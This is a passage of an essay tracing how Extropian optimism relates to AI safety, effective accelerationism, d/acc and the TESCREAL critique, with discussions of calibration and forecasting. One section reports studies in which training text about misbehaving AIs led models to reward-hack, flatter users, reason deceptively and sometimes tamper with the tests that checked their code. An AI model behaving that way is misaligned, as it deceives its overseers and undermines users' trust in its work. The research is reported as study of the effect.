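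A Czech translation, *Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998), gives his definition: a positive, empowering and rational attitude toward what individuals and groups can achieve. His main aim was to separate this attitude from religious faith, which he thought resembled it only on the surface. In 1996 he rewrote the essay for a wider readership and described twelve characteristics of dynamic optimists. Some concern how people influence outcomes. Others, which a message on the Extropians list quotes, concern how they interpret experience:

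- **Selective focus** means paying most attention to the enjoyable and constructive parts of life.
- **Refraining from complaining** means taking the world as it is, without protesting that life is unfair.
- **Questioning limits** means doubting the beliefs, including one's own, that hold people back.
- **Sense of abundance** means feeling free to act and seeing the world as full of opportunities.

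A scientist who loses a grant could use all of these habits. She could concentrate on what the reviewers liked, waste no time complaining, doubt the reviewers' claim that her method cannot work, and look for another funder. She could do all of this without misjudging her chances with the next application.

Questioning limits can still distort an estimate if a person questions nothing else. Suppose a new treatment has five encouraging reports and five discouraging ones, and a careful reader would find a fatal flaw in two from each group. Someone who checks only the discouraging reports will discard two and count five reports against three, although checking all ten would leave three on each side.

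In November 1996 a list member asked when optimism turns into blind faith, and More suggested that he start with the original essay. More gave a fuller answer in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998). He wrote that optimists acknowledge problems without letting them dominate, work hard, and change their strategies when necessary, while people with blind faith wait for an outside power to help them. This separates optimism from passivity but not from overconfidence, because a person can work hard and still greatly overestimate the odds.

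More also mixed the attitude with a forecast. He wrote that Extropians foresee cures for many ancient ailments, "requiring only that we take charge and create that future." His evidence was that more researchers were studying ageing, computers and related subjects than in all of earlier history. That is a good reason to expect progress, but taking charge may not be enough to cure a particular disease. Bostrom separated the goal from the forecast in *Transhumanist Values*, writing that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism."

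The new name came out of a discussion on the list in September 1998. A member called Dan had reported that some people disliked the word "dynamic". More had met many people who liked it, but conceded in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) that it might remind others of "dynamic tension", Charles Atlas's bodybuilding method. He considered "active", which contrasts well with "passive" but does not suggest rationality. He thought "practical" suggested both action and critical thought. He meant the change to clarify the idea, and was no less hopeful than before.

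### Yudkowsky's rule

In *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006), Yudkowsky told readers to want to believe that an iron is hot if it is hot and cool if it is cool. He warned them against accepting a welcome belief if the evidence permits it but an unwelcome one only if the evidence compels it, as people do when they check only the discouraging reports.

Forecasters call the corresponding skill calibration. A person is well calibrated if about 40% of the events they rate as 40% likely happen, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration differs from knowledge, since someone who gives every day the average chance of rain can be calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

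Some people defend a comforting bias because it makes them happier or more productive. Yudkowsky replied in *Doublethink* (2007) that nobody can know whether a bias will help without first finding out the truth, and by then it is too late for self-deception. His reply works better against a single deliberate choice than against a general habit of hopefulness, because a person could adopt the habit after seeing that it usually helps others.

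### When effort changes the odds

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success with half-hearted effort and a 40% chance with full effort. Optimism that persuades people to make a full effort doubles the odds. Once they are working that hard, the right estimate is 40%, and believing 90% doesn't raise the odds further but can lead them into a bad investment. If success is worth $1 million and full effort costs $500,000, the project loses $100,000 on average. People who believe the chance is 90% will expect to gain $400,000 and go ahead.

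Whether More's advice conflicts with Yudkowsky's depends on how confident people must be before they will work hard. Suppose a full effort has a 40% chance of success and half an effort has a 20% chance. If people work hard only when they expect at least a 30% chance, either expectation will prove accurate, because those who expect 40% will make a full effort and those who expect 20% will make half an effort. They can therefore choose the hopeful belief without deceiving themselves. But if they need to expect a 60% chance, no accurate belief will make them work hard. They have to deceive themselves, accept the lower odds that come with half an effort, or find a reason to work that doesn't depend on expecting success.

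Yudkowsky proposed such a reason in April 2022, in a post about dying "with dignity". He expected AI to kill everyone and suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved humanity's log-odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. People who accept this measure can work hard on a project they expect to fail.

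Overconfidence does more damage when a project's failure harms people other than its builders. Suppose success benefits the builders by 100, and failure harms neighbours who had no say by 200. The project does more good than harm on average only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If the true chance is 40%, the expected benefit is 40 and the expected harm is 120, but builders who believe the chance is 90% will expect a benefit of 90 and a harm of 20.

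Full effort is still better than half effort because it cuts the expected harm from 160 to 120, but the project should not go ahead. The neighbours have good reason to want an estimate from someone whose motivation does not depend on the answer.

### Hyperstition and talk of doom

A "hyperstition" is a belief or story that helps bring about what it describes. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, Land's group at Warwick, coined the word in the 1990s from "hyper" and "superstition", and Land later called hyperstition a science of self-fulfilling prophecies. The usual example of such a prophecy is a bank run. If enough depositors believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

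A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true only because somebody acts on it. A bank can run out of money because depositors believe a rumour that it will, but believing that an asteroid will hit the Earth doesn't change its path. A prediction can also prevent what it describes, as when a town builds a wall after a flood warning. People who warn about AI hope their warnings will help prevent the harm they predict.

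Verdon uses hyperstition against them. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that people who expect a bad future help steer toward it, while those who expect a good one are more likely to build it. This applies More's case for optimism to a whole society. The argument is reasonable where the outcome depends on effort, since young people who feel sure of doom may not bother to study or invest. But fear also leads people to work on safety. Verdon's argument does not show which effect is larger, and it cannot show that the warnings are false.

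Yudkowsky's warnings may already have helped speed up the development of AGI, which he did not want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. If so, the warnings were a hyperstition of sorts, although he had spread the belief that superintelligence was possible and important as well as deadly.

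Some writers on AI safety have a related worry about how pessimistic writing affects AI models, rather than human morale. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including decades of stories and essays about AIs that deceive or kill people. This material may shape how a model behaves when it is trained to play an AI assistant. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument at length in *the void* (2025), and criticised safety researchers for producing more of this material.

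Two experiments support the idea. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking but gave no examples of how to do it. The models became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and occasionally they tampered with the tests that checked their code. Documents that described Claude as honest in this respect either had no effect or improved the models' behaviour. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious misbehaviour.

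In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the amount of training text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

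These models were small by the standards of 2026, and answers to test questions are easier to study than a powerful system's actions in the world. Still, the results suggest that Verdon is right about one harm that talk of doom can do. Developers choose what their models read, so the results do not imply that people should stop talking about doom. Developers can leave out some of the frightening material or, as the drop to 9% suggests, add a good deal of reassuring material. The results are also worrying because a developer whose model can pick up bad habits from essays does not have very firm control of its character.

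### The forecasts of 1995

In its fifteenth issue, *Extropy* published "Future Forecasts" by seven people: Drexler, Max More, Mark Miller, Nick Szabo, the science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and the futurist FM-2030, who had changed his name because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. Among other things, they estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. Maxwell Tabarrok scored their predictions in June 2023, in one of the two pieces that *A double feature on the extropians* introduces.

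A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Drexler came last and that he expected people to have machines that build things atom by atom, uploaded minds, a way to revive frozen patients, and a large part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. None of this has happened. FM-2030 died in 2000, thirty years before the 100th birthday he had hoped to reach.

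The post's author replied that if these things arrive in the next 30 years, Drexler will have been wrong only by a factor of two. The commenter promised to eat a hat if more than one of them does. Another defender pointed out that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else imagined, and that the World Wide Web appeared within that time.

If a cure for ageing takes twice as long as forecast, a person who was 50 in 1995 and hoped to have it by 80 would have to wait until he was 110. An error of that size matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a technology is possible. Drexler's four misses are connected, because he expected atom-by-atom construction to make most of the other achievements possible. A single error about nanotechnology could therefore have made several of his answers wrong.

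With only seven forecasters, the scores are poor evidence about whether chosen optimism makes people forecast badly. More, who had invented dynamic optimism, did better than Drexler. A pessimistic forecast also failed, as the nanotechnological war Yudkowsky expected did not happen by 2015.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

AI forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of predictions, including some of his own, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

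| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
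| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

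Todd explained two of his mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step. On a steady exponential trend, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two missed badly. Five forecasts are too few to judge his calibration. If each range had an 80% chance of containing the answer and the errors were independent, he would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

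### Why speed does not settle danger

The forecasters who were accurate about the speed of AI progress disagreed about its danger. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was among the most accurate in Todd's comparison, and in one of its endings AI kills everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Company leaders who hope for great benefits from AI were also close to right about speed. Max More is hopeful about what AI will do for people, but in January 2026 he thought language models were nearing their limits.

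*Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on its author's reading of past predictions, finds that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what will become possible, though their dates were often too early. They have shown little ability to predict the long-term social consequences, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of prediction separately.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. Test scores and revenue figures come out every few months, so Todd could correct his mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters can't improve at predicting human extinction this way, because they can't check repeated predictions against outcomes.

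Suppose that before seeing the recent results, someone gave a 50% chance to slow and harmless progress, 30% to fast progress that turns out well, and 20% to fast progress that ends in catastrophe. The results then rule out slow progress, so the other two possibilities rise in proportion, to 60% and 40%. This person should now think catastrophe twice as likely as before, but the odds that fast progress turns out well are still three to two. Changing those odds would take evidence about safety itself, such as whether the training that keeps today's models well behaved still works on more capable ones.

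## Who claims the transhumanist inheritance, 2022 to 2026

The founders of e/acc did not present themselves as heirs of the Extropians. When Guillaume Verdon announced the movement, he called it a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", as The New Atlantis quotes him. Older Extropians claimed the inheritance on his behalf. People in AI safety can also claim it, and some critics think the two camps are branches of one family.

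### Extropians on e/acc

Giulio Prisco has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a December 2023 issue of his newsletter Turing Church, he wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He saw it as a new instance of a spirit that Extropianism shares with cosmism, the hope of spreading minds through the universe, and Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and machines. He looked for reasons not to join e/acc and found none. Its members mostly discussed AI, but he thought e/acc was about everything the Extropians mailing list used to discuss, from nanotechnology and uploading to cryptocurrency and space. His one reservation was that explaining life and consciousness might require new physics.

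Prisco knew the Extropians as an insider, so his sense of a likeness deserves some weight. But he met e/acc a year and a half after it began, and he could not tell from its mood what its founders had read. In his account of a later conversation with Max More, also in Turing Church, he says he is moving away from the label "transhumanist" in favour of "Extropian".

More made a stronger claim in an essay of 29 October 2024. In his summary, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he writes that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several singularitarian writers. He adds that the blogger Noah Smith had noticed its "extropian enthusiasm". More concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong", but he thinks its founders misdescribe transhumanism, and he criticises their advice to follow the will of the universe. This criticism fits his 2003 warning that extropy is a metaphor,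 not a force. He also proposes his own version, "long/acc" (longevity accelerationism), which starts from the importance of extending life.

Unacknowledged influence is hard to prove, because the usual proof is an acknowledgement. Verdon may have picked up Extropian ideas from people who got them from the list, without learning where they came from. That would be real influence, but it would look the same as if he had just read the same economists and science fiction. The best sign of direct influence is the name of his company, Extropic.

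More also has an interest in a generous view of the movement's influence. His website, *Strategic Philosopher*, credits the Extropy Institute with thought leadership on AI, the singularity and Bitcoin. The institute closed in May 2006, more than two years before Bitcoin's design was published. Some subscribers to its mailing list had worked on earlier digital money, so the credit belongs to them.

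David McFadzean claims more than either of them. According to a summary of *The Future Is Extropian*, he traces prediction markets and network states to the list, as well as Bitcoin, AGI research and rationalism. He credits this influence to the list's norms, which allowed blunt criticism in good faith and wild speculation if it was carefully reasoned. The summary does not include e/acc among the descendants, and it raises the question of how much of the essay is an attempt to claim credit.

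One item on McFadzean's list, the network state, does appear in e/acc writing. A network state is an online community that acquires land and governs itself, an idea associated with the investor Balaji Srinivasan. In a side note to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord imagine many such states competing for members and money until a few good forms of government emerge. If McFadzean is right about where the idea came from, e/acc got it second-hand, since the note credits only Srinivasan.

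### The charge of anthropocentrism

Verdon and bayeslord mention transhumanism mainly to say how they differ from it. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path forward, and predict that people will one day see that view as they now see the belief that the universe revolves around the Earth. Verdon considers himself a "post-humanist". In the notes, he and bayeslord also argue that humans would never have emerged if every earlier species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots.

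This is mostly wrong as a description of transhumanists. The Extropian Principles of the mid-1990s recommended uploading, and Hans Moravec was happy for machines to succeed biological people altogether. The philosopher Émile Torres, who dislikes both movements, points out in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology either. Torres also quotes Verdon praising efforts to augment people with machines as the "transhumanist path forward".

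More's philosophy and the e/acc notes still differ. Imagine two futures in which conscious minds fill the galaxy. In one, the people alive today can upload themselves and take part. In the other, they die and machines carry on without them. More's philosophy gives a strong reason to prefer the first, because it starts with individuals who want to live longer and become more capable. The e/acc notes give hardly any reason to prefer it, since both futures contain the same amount of intelligence.

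The argument from evolution does not close this gap, because an offshoot can either leave its parent species alive, as when two populations settle on different islands, or replace it. Neanderthals would have had good reason to fear modern humans, whatever modern humans later achieved.

### Andreessen's patron saints

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists 56 "patron saints" for readers to study in place of notes and citations. The list includes Nick Land, Ray Kurzweil, and the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, but omits Max More, Tom Bell, Robin Hanson, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge.

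The list overlaps with More's reading list of 1998. Both include Friedrich Hayek and David Friedman. Andreessen also lists a fictional character, John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, among the real authors. He includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of the Italian Futurism that Prisco admires, and paraphrases Marinetti's manifesto, replacing poetry with technology. Bertrand Russell is an odd choice for a list of optimists, given his gloomy forecast of 1963.

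Andreessen borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" but reverses his view of it. Land thought that people serve the process, while Andreessen insists that "It serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Andreessen also departs from Kurzweil, who thought the Law of Accelerating Returns would hold without help despite almost any obstacle. Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward to make sure that the law comes true.

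Andreessen comes closest to More when he attacks the precautionary principle and counts the people who die while they wait for a technology. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But More, in his Proactionary Principle, also asks people to count the harm a technology does, while Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of what he calls a demoralisation campaign.

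The two men differ more on changing human beings than their language suggests. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. He also endorses what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which in Andreessen's words means "taking people as they are", whereas Extropians wanted to change them. Andreessen does look forward to machines that augment human intelligence, but a free-market economist could agree with most of the manifesto without accepting any transhumanist ideas.

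### Doomers who kept the rest of the programme

Yudkowsky and Bostrom still hope for much of what the Extropians hoped for. Yudkowsky would use the years gained from a ban to make people more intelligent. In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom treats a vastly longer life as what people stand to gain.

Others in AI safety describe themselves in similar terms. When someone on Twitter asked for a word for people who are e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

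These remarks are good evidence about the people who made them, but AI safety is now much larger than the circle around its founders. A programmer can worry that a model will deceive its developers without having an opinion about mind uploading. Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, that many effective altruists accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism.

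### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen a month after the manifesto in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that radical technology could make the future vastly brighter, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. He illustrated the dispute with three pictures. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

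He called his alternative d/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive and decentralised, among other things. The programme of Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) adds democracy and "differential" progress. It also lists technologies that supporters want to speed up, including secure software, protection against disease, longer lives, decentralised AI, sturdier physical infrastructure and tools that help the public judge what is true.

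An invented example shows why the direction of technological progress could matter more than its speed. Suppose ten groups try to release an engineered disease, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Then suppose new technology doubles the number of groups, but better vaccines, air filters and early detection cut each group's chance to 1%. The chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 18%, so the more advanced world is safer.

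The idea has a long history among people close to the Extropians. Drexler and Kurzweil wanted defences to stay ahead of hostile nanotechnology, and Bostrom called the general policy "differential technological development". Buterin also had direct contact with both groups. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares and the long-standing AI safety funder Jaan Tallinn were among those who gave him feedback on the essay. Hanson, the old Extropian, joined him on the Devcon panel.

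Buterin's plan is also relevant to Yudkowsky's argument on the old list for the Sysop, his peacekeeping machine. Yudkowsky assumed that attack would be easier than defence. If defence became easier, many independent people could live side by side without a ruler. But few technologies are purely defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and d/acc works only if defenders usually use it first.

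### Buterin against Verdon, 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated for over an hour and a half in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z crypto, a division of Andreessen's investment firm. The episode first appeared on 25 March, and the firm re-released it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The two men spent much of the first half hour on thermodynamics, then turned to their main disagreement, whether anyone can steer acceleration. The programme notes sum up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control.

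Coinlive reports that Buterin did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. But he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. He also argued that more computing power cannot speed up work that depends on understanding people's individual circumstances. He said that in American cities, some people build advanced technology while others nearby are homeless.

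His two numbers make sense for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so a four-year delay would allow 240 million deaths, or 3% of the world's population. Even if AGI would have prevented all of them, waiting would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three percentage points. After a 400-year wait, AGI would come too late for everyone now living. Bostrom's 2003 calculation implies that someone who gave future generations equal weight might accept even that delay.

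By December 2026 Buterin was also arguing with people in AI safety. In a reply to the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, he criticised "Plan C", under which laboratories that care about safety would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that the plan could create mistrust among the laboratories that care about safety. This is plausible, because two companies that each think they are the safe one have a reason to race each other.

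EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin prefers distributed defences, open access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight. He fears that one group will gain a decisive lead, and Mark Miller raised the same fear in his own debate with Yudkowsky. Open access has a drawback that Plan C avoids, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

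### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru argue that outsiders should see the quarrel as a dispute within one tradition, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism, which Torres used to accept, is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

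In Truthdig, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet wide. E/acc and longtermism would sit about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Torres calls their disagreement a "family dispute" and gives several reasons:

- Both want a civilisation that spreads through space and supports as large a population as possible.
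- Both admire the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon wants to climb it, and the longtermist Toby Ord has proposed a further level for the whole universe.
- Both want to preserve the "light of consciousness", and both think technological stagnation is dangerous.
- Both generally distrust government, though longtermists make an exception for AGI and a few other technologies.

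Torres also writes that Yudkowsky's institute was founded to accelerate the development of AI, which is exactly what e/acc wants now. This is mostly right, although its mission already called for the AI to be Friendly.

Torres describes e/acc as in many ways "an updated version of Extropianism centered around AGI". The evidence is the name Extropic, the shared faith in markets, and the similarity between Andreessen's remark about murder and the Proactionary Principle. Apart from the name, these are similarities between doctrines that many other people also hold. Some accelerationists may not mind the label. A column in Prospect reports that Andreessen has embraced the word "TESCREAList", which its inventors meant as a criticism.

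The camps have similar hopes for the next million years, but Yudkowsky and Verdon are at opposite ends on policy for the next five years. On policy, Torres, who according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, is close to Yudkowsky.

### Safety as a rebranding

In the University of Antwerp working paper *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In Gleiberman's account, transhumanists realised by the late 1990s that their libertarian and wildly optimistic image was a liability. Some of them, including Bostrom, founded new organisations and presented the same goals as humanitarian work, which Gleiberman calls "transhumanitarianism".

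Gleiberman distinguishes transhumanists who promised to save lives from those who stressed the risk of extinction. In the first group, the Singularity Institute asked in 2002 whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and Aubrey de Grey pointed out that ageing kills over 100,000 people a day. Gleiberman considers stressing extinction the more effective strategy, because a movement that admits the dangers of its own project is harder to attack, much as a vaccine protects by exposing the body to a weakened germ.

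The best evidence for deliberate rebranding is a 2002 strategy document by the transhumanist James Hughes. He urged the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly shared. Gleiberman is also right that many people who warned about AI still wanted someone to build it.

But the fear of AI is older than the strategy. Vinge warned of extinction in 1993, and members of the list were arguing about a malicious AI by 1996. They were mostly talking to other enthusiasts, who did not need a respectable cover story. The theory also fits the later history badly, because a campaign secretly meant to get superintelligence built would hardly ask governments to ban it.

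### Brennan's objections

Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can help confused outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on very little, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech.

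Brennan mainly objects that Torres turns these shared premises into a single creed and treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as though they held them all. Torres does make some of the missing distinctions in Truthdig, describing effective altruism as a "broad tent" with many members who take little interest in AGI, and the differences between longtermism and e/acc as "not trivial". That answers part of the objection, but the conclusion that the two camps are practically interchangeable still doesn't hold, because one wants governments to stop what the other is trying to build.

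Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes a factual disagreement for a philosophical one. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Longtermists should take that risk more seriously than other people do, but they work on AI instead because they think it is even more dangerous. Someone who shared all their values but expected AI to be harmless would worry about climate change instead.

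In the essay, Brennan is harshest about Torres's own proposals, which have included slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines to stay alive. This may be a good reason to reject Torres's politics, but it has no bearing on the movements' ancestry.

The disagreement arises partly because the participants define "Extropianism" differently. Brennan defines it as the belief that people should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, a definition that is nearly the same as cosmism and could cover much of both camps. Torres defines it as libertarian transhumanism, which favours e/acc's claim. The scholarly article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as "distinctly schismatic" and More's efforts to guard his own version of it as futile.

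### The evidence for descent compared

The table separates three kinds of evidence: records such as dates, messages and citations; what people say about themselves; and mere resemblance. The records do not depend on anyone's definition.

| Test | AI safety | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| People and institutions | Documented: Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, all members of the list, founded an institute in 2000. Bostrom and Sandberg also debated AI there. | Documented: the founders launched it on Twitter in 2022. Self-description: Prisco, an Extropian, felt at home in it a year and a half later. |
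| Texts cited | Documented: Bostrom's paper on existential risks cites Hanson's 1998 exchange and Yudkowsky's early work. | Documented: the founding notes cite England and Land but no Extropian. Andreessen names Land and Kurzweil. |
| Doctrines | Documented: the same people carried arguments about self-improving AI and its goals from the list into the new field. Self-description: some "doomers" say they favour nearly all other technology. | Likeness: free markets, distrust of planners, growth without limit and deliberate optimism. The name Extropic suggests a debt but does not prove one. |

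AI safety's descent from the Extropians is better documented than effective accelerationism's, though the documents concern its founders and contain little about the thousands of people who joined later. AI safety has also moved further from the Extropian Principles. The Extropians of 1998 wanted to speed up the evolution of intelligence and distrusted any board of experts with the power to forbid things, whereas Yudkowsky now wants an international authority to forbid the most important step in that evolution, the development of superhuman AI.

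E/acc is closer to the Principles on markets, regulation and speed. None of these beliefs is unusual, but few movements have combined them with a welcome for machine minds and deliberate optimism about the result. The combination is weaker evidence of descent than it looks, because Verdon could have assembled it from Hayek, Kurzweil and Land, all of whom are cited or praised by his allies or in his own notes. E/acc departs from More on whom the future is for, since he wanted progress to benefit the individuals who take part in it.

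An early message in which Verdon, swarthy or bayeslord discussed the Extropian Principles could change this comparison. It would document More's "unacknowledged roots", which are now a plausible guess.
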